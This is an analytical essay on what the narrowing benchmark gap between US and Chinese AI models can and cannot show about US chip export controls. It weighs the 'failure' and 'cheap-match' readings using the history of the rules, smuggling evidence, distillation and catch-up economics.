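# What narrowing US–China AI benchmark gaps can and cannot show about chip export controls

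## The controls, the narrowing gap and the two readings of it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The reasoning behind these export controls is that AI models take enormous amounts of computation to build and run, so a country short of the best chips should end up with weaker models, or get equally good ones later. Four years on, Chinese models score close to American ones on many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Some analysts take this as evidence that the controls are failing. Others see it as what normally happens when one group of developers follows another, because the followers quickly catch up on whatever has become cheap to do but stay behind on what is still expensive.

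Published estimates of the gap differ partly because they were made at different times and in different units. Kumar and Sahu, in *From Chips to LLMs*, cite a Stanford estimate that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 2.7 percent in March 2026, and they conclude that the controls have not, on the face of it, created a significant gap between models. In July, after new releases from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then stood third in one global ranking, but by September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as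 models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might be up to nine months behind and listed export controls among the causes. The units matter because two models can be a few points apart on a test and most of a year apart in time.

People have also drawn opposite policy conclusions from the same trend. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, urged Washington in July to tighten the controls because Chinese rivals were closing in, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic competes with those firms. Whether a narrow gap counts against the controls depends first on what they were meant to achieve.

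### What the controls restrict, and why

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the controls in a speech in September 2022. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reprints the passage.

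The first rules followed on October 7. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, stated a narrower purpose in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". DIGITIMES reported that a Commerce official, Thea Kendler, also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a reason. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw a larger aim. Its paper *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) described the rules as designed to "freeze" China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

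The rules covered a chip only if it passed two thresholds, one for processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which the chips in a cluster exchange data. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, therefore sold China versions of its best products with full processing power and a slower interconnect. To make one of them, the A800, it only had to blow electrical fuses already present on the A100. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives this account in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not fix the rules until October 2023. The new rules closed loopholes, and their stated target was again chips "critical for military advantage", according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg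 in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, a much weaker chip. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20 as well, but that summer it agreed to grant licences. In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip just below Nvidia's newest generation. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, with the stated aim of maintaining American "technological superiority". Under the rule, officials would judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming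 that they would refuse it. Exporters had to show, among other things, that shipments of a chip to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

Researchers whom Tang and Tran cite expected the rule to allow China just under a million H200s. But in January Beijing told customs agents to block the chips and companies to avoid buying them unless necessary, and in April the US Commerce Secretary said that Nvidia had not sold any, according to Kumar and Sahu. In July another Commerce official still spoke of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing let in a limited number from August, case by case, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about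 10,000 each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Chinese companies can also rent time on advanced chips in other countries without importing any, but a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 brings large rentals under the licensing system. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers data centers that give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That is roughly 570 chips at the speed limit in the January rule. A week later, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026)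 attributed delays to Chinese flagship models to both the new rule and American companies' efforts to stop others from copying their models. Because the two came together, it is hard to know how much of the delay to attribute to each.

This history makes it hard to judge "the controls" as a single policy. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model unsettled stock markets in January 2025, reported training R1's predecessor, V3, on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally under the 2022 rules. Its success is therefore stronger evidence about the first version of the policy than about the version in force when R1 came out. In 2026, some of the shortage of H200s in China was the Chinese government's own choice, so if Chinese models fell behind for lack of those chips, US controls would not be the only cause.

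The stated aims of the controls also differ. Morrison Foerster describes the long-run effort as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get to develop and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Tang and Tran find it unresolved whether the objective is to cap Chinese capability, slow its advance or only shape the conditions in which it develops, and they add that nobody has settled how to measure success. If the aim is a cap, any Chinese progress beyond it is a failure, even if the American lead grows. If the aim is to keep certain chips out of weapons programs, the average score of a commercial chatbot is almost irrelevant. If the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips, the relevant evidence is in the chip market, where, by Kumar and Sahu's figures, China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025. Benchmark gaps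 bear most directly on the aim of slowing China down to preserve a lead, and "failing" below means failing at that aim.

### Building, running and copying a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be math exam questions or bugs in real software that the model has to fix, and the score is often the percentage it gets right. Equal scores show that two models did equally well on those tasks, but not what it cost to reach that level, who reached it first, or how the models would do on harder tasks.

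Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, testing and running AI models. Most of the argument about chips concerns training runs, in which a developer feeds a model a vast amount of data and adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior, until its outputs improve. DeepSeek's paper on V3 reports 2,788,000 hours of chip time for training, which CSIS prices at about $5.6 million. Ten thousand H800s would take under twelve days to supply those hours. But a developer also needs compute for earlier experiments and failed attempts, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom CSIS quotes, warns against estimating a model's cost from its final run.

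Training a model takes a large amount of computation before release, whereas the computation needed to run it (inference) grows with the number of users and the length of the jobs they set. A company can therefore have enough chips to train an excellent model and put it through every benchmark, but too few to offer it to a whole economy. Kumar and Sahu see something like this in China. DeepSeek's V4, which the lab previewed in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, so operators must spread it over many chips, and chips running a large model can spend up to half their time communicating. A shortage of domestic chips and slow connections between them limit its wider use. If export controls are limiting use in this way, benchmark scores will not show it.

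A developer can also reach a good score with fewer chips than the leader used through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. Because the weaker model learns from finished answers, its developer can skip part of the search that the stronger model's developer had to do. ABC News reports that US officials accuse Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation". To the extent that the accusation is true, part of the narrowing comes from a method that restrictions on chip sales do not cover and that depends on having a leader to learn from.

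### Two readings of one trend

A convergence result is a report that the score gap between the best US model and the best Chinese model has shrunk or is small. The failure reading is that such results show the controls are not significantly holding back Chinese AI. CSIS reported that many commentators took this view after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. It granted the view some merit but rejected the further claim that high-performance AI does not need large numbers of advanced chips. Kumar and Sahu come close to the failure reading. They observe that the gap in chips grew while the gap in models shrank, which suggests to them that better hardware is not turning into better models.

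This is a claim about cause and effect, and so it involves a comparison with a world that nobody can observe. Call the actual gap G, and call G₀ the counterfactual gap, the one that would exist had there been no export controls. Then

effect of the controls = G − G₀

and the failure reading holds that this difference is close to zero. A convergence result is at best a measurement of G. Suppose Chinese models trail by seven months. If they would have trailed by six months anyway, the controls have bought the United States one month, and the failure reading is roughly right. If they would have drawn level, the controls account for all seven. The measured gap is the same in both cases.

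The cheap-match reading holds that followers match the leaders on tasks that now need little compute and trail on tasks that still need a lot. It starts from the observation that the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. CSIS cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms and model designs yield a threefold improvement each year. If this means a threefold saving in compute, a capability that took the leader 90 units would take 30 a year later and 10 the year after. A follower with a ninth of the leader's chips could then match that capability after two years, but by then the leader would have used its own compute on something harder. This account does not involve export controls, and it would apply equally to a French or Canadian developer that could buy any chip it liked but had less money than the leaders.

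The failure reading is about what a policy has done, while the cheap-match reading is about which tasks followers can do. Both, either or neither could be true, though public argument tends to treat confirming one as refuting the other.

| | The controls widen the gap | The controls do not widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese models match US models on all tasks** | Without the controls, China would be ahead. Neither reading is right. | Chips are not holding China back. The failure reading is right and the cheap-match reading is wrong. |
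| **Chinese models match US models only on cheap tasks** | Chip shortages add to the lag on expensive tasks. The cheap-match reading is right and the failure reading is wrong. | China trails on expensive tasks for other reasons, such as money or a late start. Both readings are right. |

The upper left cell, where the controls work and China is level, describes a country with enough engineers, electricity and money to take the lead, which the controls have prevented. The lower right cell, where China is behind for other reasons, causes more problems in practice. A defender of the controls who shows that Chinese models do badly on expensive tasks has established a gap, but still has to show that the controls contributed to it.

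The table's two columns are also a simplification, because an effect can be large or small and whether it is "important" is a matter of judgement. The controls might even have narrowed the gap by pushing Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently, a possibility that belongs in the right-hand column. Kumar and Sahu think that Chinese developers who could not easily get Nvidia's chips chose to optimise for efficiency. CSIS notes that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with a slow interconnect, the kind the 2022 rules had left available to it.

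### How much an observation should move a belief

Probability theory has a standard way of expressing how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then gives the new belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

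Prior odds are the odds before the observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it.

Suppose a lamp goes out, and the cause is either a blown bulb or a power cut in the whole street. Bulbs blow more often than the power fails, so say the odds are 4 to 1 for the bulb, a probability of 80 percent. You press the switch and nothing happens. That was practically certain in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many times you press it. Then you see that the house opposite is dark. In a power cut the chance of that is perhaps 90 percent, since the neighbors may own a generator. With a blown bulb it is perhaps 10 percent, because they would have to be out or asleep. The likelihood ratio for the bulb is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one ninth, so the odds for the bulb fall to 4 to 9. A power cut now has a probability of about 69 percent.

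The dead switch fits the power-cut theory perfectly, but it fits the other theory just as well, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Somebody already convinced of a power cut might still offer it as proof. Evidence favors one theory only to the extent that it is more probable under that theory than under the other, however probable it is under either.

The failure reading and the cheap-match reading may both be true, so they can't serve as rival hypotheses the way the bulb and the power cut did. The hypotheses to compare are that the controls have widened the gap to an important degree and that they have not. Neither predicts a benchmark score without an auxiliary assumption about how scores depend on chips, and the cheap-match reading provides one. If followers soon match whatever has become cheap, and a benchmark consists mostly of such tasks, then a small gap in scores is likely whether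 or not the controls have had an effect, and the ratio is close to 1. If scores instead follow compute closely, and the controls have cut China's supply, then a small gap would be surprising if the policy works, and should considerably reduce confidence that it does.

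## The case that convergence shows the controls are failing

Washington restricted chip sales to keep Chinese AI behind, but Chinese models now score close to American ones. People who think the controls are failing judge them by whether they kept China behind, so to them it hardly matters how many chips China lacks. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three "during a period when the U.S. has steadily ramped up export controls". If denying China compute preserved a lead, the lead should have held as the rules tightened.

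Critics put the case most strongly in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to ...* reported that, days before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had described Chinese labs as "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote that export controls and American companies' enormous spending on data centers both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

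Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, had reached a more careful version of this conclusion a year earlier, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Miller credits the controls with holding back Chinese chipmaking and keeping Chinese companies from building AI data centers abroad. But he saw no significant gap between Chinese and American models on established benchmarks, and concluded that chip controls "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". The controls might still be limiting how widely Chinese companies can offer their models. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably for lack of chips, although media reports suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were unused. Miller allowed that the gap might grow as American companies built larger clusters, but it had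 narrowed over the previous three years.

The best-known critic is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in May 2025, "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure." He argued that it had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster (Fortune, 2025). BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) reports that he was objecting to a Biden administration plan to sort the world's chip buyers into three tiers, and to the billions of dollars in sales that American companies had lost. Neither complaint depends on how well Chinese models score on benchmarks. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) points out that Huang also had an obvious commercial interest.

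Huang's later statements fit less well with the view that the controls are failing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, he said that China already had "plenty of compute", but that the United States was ahead and had a hundred times as much compute as anywhere else. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he says that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and he does not claim that the controls have failed. His principle makes little sense unless chips still give a country an advantage.

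### Three accounts of how the controls fail

Critics explain the narrow gap in three ways: restricted chips reach Chinese companies anyway, chips are scarce but clever engineering makes up for it, or scarcity has driven so much innovation that the controls have backfired. A small difference in scores is consistent with all three, but they differ on how much compute China has and on what would happen if Washington enforced its rules strictly.

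| Account | Advanced compute available to Chinese developers | Expected result of strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips get through** | Plentiful, through smuggling and rental abroad | Shortages appear, and the gap widens some months later |
| **Efficiency makes up for scarcity** | Scarce | Little change in the gap |
| **Scarcity has backfired** | Scarce, until Chinese chipmakers fill the need | More innovation, and a gap that narrows further |

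The evidence that chips get through has become much stronger. On December 4, 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At 1,000 watts each, the rating of Nvidia's B200, that would be about 1.5 million chips, or fewer if the figure includes cooling and other equipment. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) bases part of the case on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. Much of the difference comes from servers that pass through other countries. Some are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests AI hardware.

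Huang no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nobody has established how many chips have been smuggled, which *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) calls the most important question the hearings left open. Even a large number of smuggled chips could be small compared with the American supply. SemiAnalysis believes that the leak is large and that Chinese labs are still short of compute.

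Tencent and Alibaba responded to the November 2026 rule on remote access by warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. They would have had little reason to warn of this if they could always get compute another way, so these early reactions suggest that overseas data centers had been supplying them with a useful amount of compute, and that Washington can cut some of it off. McGuire therefore treats the leaks as a reason to tighten the controls.

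Some people accept that China is short of chips but argue that efficiency gains can compensate. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources but predicts that the controls will "largely fail" on their own. Developers can improve models through better algorithms and designs, and DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Huang made a similar argument on the podcast, saying that chips improve by about 25 percent a year, whereas better computer science can raise performance tenfold.

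But an efficient method helps any lab that adopts it. Suppose an American lab has ten units of compute and a Chinese lab has one, but the Chinese lab gets ten times as much out of each unit, so the two are level. If the American lab then learns the method, it has the equivalent of a hundred units against ten, and the ten-to-one ratio returns. Efficiency could permanently cancel the shortage only if Chinese labs kept their methods secret or if additional compute stopped adding much capability. Secrecy is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's practice of publishing its methods. Gregory Allen of CSIS testified to Congress that American companies already knew some of those methods when DeepSeek described them (Allen 2025, *DeepSeek*).

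It is also unclear whether Chinese labs have been more efficient overall. According to CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that even the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much compute as Western ones for the same performance. The Decoder gives an average cost of $0.94 per task for Kimi K3. That is about half the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was rated its equal in early assessments, but close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated better. Prices reflect profit margins as well as computing costs, so these figures are only a rough guide to efficiency.

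A stronger claim is that the controls backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the rules "may actually be accelerating" China's progress, because Chinese engineers short of chips had to find new ways to train models, while Americans with plenty felt less pressure to economize. The argument was conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being true, and those claims covered only the final training run.

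Some later research fits the idea that scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that after October 2022 Chinese research shifted toward subjects such as model compression and more efficient ways of adapting a model. The paper also counts forks, the copies that programmers make of a public software project to use or change it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project for projects linked to China and 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The paper describes these findings as associations. The shift shows that Chinese developers adapted, but not that their models ended up better than they would have been with more chips.

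Export controls backfire only if the ingenuity they prompt recovers more time than the chip shortage takes away, which is hard to show. If a shortage sets Chinese labs back by nine months and the resulting ingenuity recovers five, scarcity has spurred innovation, but the labs are still four months behind where they would have been without the controls.

Others argue that the controls have backfired in the chip market. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller wrote in late 2026 that they were "visibly backfiring" by pushing Chinese firms toward local suppliers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out. The AP's report, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), describes Huawei overtaking Nvidia there. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6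 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed for *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026), called this "inconceivable in October 2022".

This may turn out to be the policy's most serious drawback, but a benchmark gap is a poor measure of it. China could build a rival chip industry while its models stay behind, or match American models while still depending on Nvidia. Mueller also points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency and discouraging purchases from Nvidia, so some of the shift would probably have happened anyway.

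Brookings and Chatham House each combine smuggling and efficiency in a single argument. Both can be true to a degree, but they are competing explanations of the same model, because a developer that had more of the restricted chips had less of a shortage to make up for through efficiency.

### What the inference takes for granted

Narrowing benchmark gaps are evidence that the controls are failing only if four assumptions hold. The first is that scores track the capability the controls were meant to limit. Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test can matter. According to Axios, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see, but early assessments placed it below both overall. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor, judged it equal in coding sessions to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which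 would put it roughly four to six months behind. If scores don't track the relevant capability, Chinese models could match American ones on a test while remaining well behind on what Washington cares about, and the result would be weak evidence about the policy.

Inferring from a small gap that the controls are failing also requires that compute limits the scores. If a developer can reach the same score by distilling a stronger model or hiring better researchers, a small gap is likely even if the controls have severely cut China's compute. Distillation is the usual explanation, but it may not account for everything. The Decoder reports that Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone".

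Critics who stress efficiency deny that compute is the main limit. If compute has stopped mattering for AI capability in general, they are right that the controls can't hold China back, but they need evidence about what compute does, which a convergence result doesn't supply. Compute may have stopped mattering only on the benchmarks in question, in which case the controls may still be slowing China on harder tasks. AI Frontiers quotes Liang, DeepSeek's founder, as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

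The inference also assumes that the controls were tight enough, and in force long enough, to have an effect. This is doubtful for the DeepSeek models that started the argument. Allen reports that US officials expected the 2022 rules to leave China with the V100, a chip from 2017. Instead, Nvidia's altered chips stayed legal for a year, during which its disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. R1 appeared 27 months after the first rules but only 15 months after Washington corrected them, and data centers could keep the chips they already had. If the controls had barely begun to work, R1's success is weak evidence of what tighter ones would do.

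That defense weakens with time. Kimi K3 came out 33 months after the correction, long enough for most labs to want new hardware. Defenders can answer that smuggling and overseas rental kept Chinese labs supplied, and there is good evidence for both. But a policy that its targets can evade for years is failing in practice, even if a better-enforced one would succeed. The leaks therefore count against the controls as Washington has run them, but leave the idea of restricting chips largely untested.

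Finally, the argument requires that the gap without the controls would have been at least as wide as the one we see. If it would have been narrower, the policy succeeded even though the gap is narrow. In April 2025, Allen asked Congress, "where might [China's industry] be if U.S. policy had been different?" Asia Society's comparison of the gap before and after the controls does not answer this, because other things also changed in those years, including the talent and money available to Chinese labs. Miller estimates what Chinese chipmaking would have become without the controls, but makes no such estimate for AI models, where the judgement rests on benchmark scores.

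### Who expected a wide gap

One argument that the controls are failing does not depend on estimating what would have happened without them. Some supporters of the policy predicted it would leave China far behind. If they were defining success, the absence of a wide gap should count against them.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is the clearest case. In February 2021, before the controls, he told senators that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses ‘urgency’ in countering China on artificial intelligence*. He later publicly thanked the Commerce official Alan Estevez for the chip controls, according to the transcript of the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge*. In May 2024 he put the lead at two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity", and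 expected the United States to stay well ahead for a while (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* links his estimate to chip shortages and sanctions.

Only eight months later, DeepSeek released R1. Allen judged DeepSeek's models of that month comparable to the best American ones from the summer of 2024, which makes the lag about half a year. Schmidt had already changed his mind. In November 2024 he said that restricting hardware and network performance had "worked for a while" (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He thought that Chinese firms had since matched American hardware. That was too pessimistic. Miller cites an official estimate that Huawei would make just 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China legally imported about a million from Nvidia in 2024.

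Others had expectations similar to Schmidt's. The Middle East Institute wrote in 2024 that Chinese firms' lack of advanced hardware made the step from ideas to applications "often practically insurmountable". According to Gordon, when Kimi K3 appeared in 2026, Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic favors tighter controls, was among those who had expected a Chinese model to take at least another six months to approach the best American ones. SemiAnalysis' remark about labs "too compute poor" to reach the frontier has proved more accurate than the reaction to it suggested, since early assessments still placed Kimi K3 below the top American models.

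Some forecasts of a wide gap were based on factors other than chips. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would probably keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. American Affairs attributes part of the surprise at DeepSeek to the belief that Chinese companies can only copy. The failure of forecasts based on such reasons is not evidence about export controls. Eric Schmidt's estimate of two to three years also seems to have been based at least partly on impressions from a trip to China, which he describes in an interview on his website.

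The main reply is that other people who took the controls seriously expected a narrow gap. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, forecast parity. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI, agreed as early as 2023 that Chinese models were closer to one year behind than five or ten, in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025), Blablová and Rahman wrote that China's weaker hardware "doesn't prevent" its developers from training frontier models but makes it much more costly. On that view, the controls can be effective even when scores are close, because they hurt Chinese developers on cost and scale.

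This reply works only for people who made such forecasts. Schmidt expected hardware restrictions to hold China back and thought the US was years ahead. The narrow gap is evidence against that belief, and a supporter who shared it can't now defend it by citing someone else's prediction of parity. The gap is much weaker evidence against the claim that the controls have set China back several months, since China could easily still be months behind even though the forecast of several years was wrong.

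## The case that followers match cheap tasks and trail on expensive ones

Lennart Heim supported the export controls and, in April 2025, led compute research at a center of RAND, an American policy institute. That month, he predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would "likely match" US models in 2025. He thought this would matter less than people supposed, because the United States would still have roughly ten times as much compute.

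Heim argues that training one flagship model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, which has many other uses. He compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many of them or try out many designs, and each unit costs more. Similarly, China can give one project all the chips it needs, but then has fewer left for experiments, other labs and serving customers. The version of the article on RAND's site, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), has a chart giving the United States 77 percent of total compute and China 12 percent, which is closer to six to one than ten to one. If AI systems become what Heim calls "virtual employees", the country with more compute can employ more of them, even if both countries' best models are equally good.

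Heim did not think Washington had run the controls well. Besides the altered Nvidia chips, he described how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, which gave China about as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100s. He still argued that the controls had "substantially slowed" China, but did not estimate by how much. He also thought they might hurt more later, as training runs needed larger clusters. China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and would have to use more energy and solve harder engineering problems.

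Heim's forecast turned out slightly too favorable to China. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. Heim's account still leaves unexplained how a country with a tenth of the compute could get within months of the leader. It could do so because matching a model takes much less compute than being first.

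### Why matching costs less than leading

The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to introduce a simple model of how capabilities spread. The performance p that a developer gets by investing i dollars is

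p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Better chips improve the first function and better algorithms improve the second.

These improvements have two effects. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the leaders advance too (the performance effect). A company with a large budget gains a new capability first, a company with a moderate budget gains it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then, the company with the large budget has capabilities that the other two lack.

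The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, where the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget can't improve them much further. The basic model assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods, but Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders have raised their budgets faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret. Both widen the gap, while published model parameters narrow it by letting others use a model without training it.

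Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually catch up more generally, because of diminishing returns. They start from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's training compute C to its loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. With their value of 0.155 for α, ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the rest of the loss. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year, while chips and algorithms improve for both. The difference in loss between the two grows for a little over three years and then shrinks toward zero, even though the second developer's advantage in compute keeps growing.

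They are less sure that this holds for models trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or on data generated by other models, both of which are now important methods. They are also unsure about contests, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins. They find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on a task that requires several correct answers in a row.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes all three of them, makes the conclusion depend on the measure. The team proves that on any scale with a maximum, such as a percentage score, the gap eventually closes however unequal the growth in compute. On a scale without a maximum, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is itself very slow. To illustrate, they imagine one software engineer who wants an AI system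 to get short pieces of code right, and who after a while hardly notices the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. A second engineer wants the system to complete the longest job it can, and keeps benefiting from more compute. Export controls that restrict a rival's compute may therefore preserve a lasting advantage on work like the second engineer's, but they only delay the rival on work like the first's.

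Cheaper training helps everyone, but a follower also benefits from knowing that the goal is achievable. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs released similar models within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken only a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative.

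SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this as a cycle in which a leading lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and close the gap. If that is right, a narrow gap late in one cycle is a poor guide to the gap at the start of the next.

Ho doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. US labs can copy Chinese methods too, and even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has evidently not eliminated their need for research compute.

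### What distillation adds

Distillation helps followers more than leaders because it requires a stronger model to learn from. It can greatly reduce the training computation needed for a narrow task. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also by Ho, reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation used to train the larger model.

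Distillation seems to save less compute across a broad range of tasks. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the method cut the compute needed severalfold on a test of science questions but by orders of magnitude on a math test. Olmo 3, an openly published model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data, and distillation was only part of the reason. Epoch AI's Ho guesses from such cases that distillation can reduce a follower's disadvantage "several times", but probably not tenfold.

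Distillation also can't transfer everything to a much smaller model. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while its 32-billion-parameter copy scored 72.6 percent and its 1.5-billion-parameter copy scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. A developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings.

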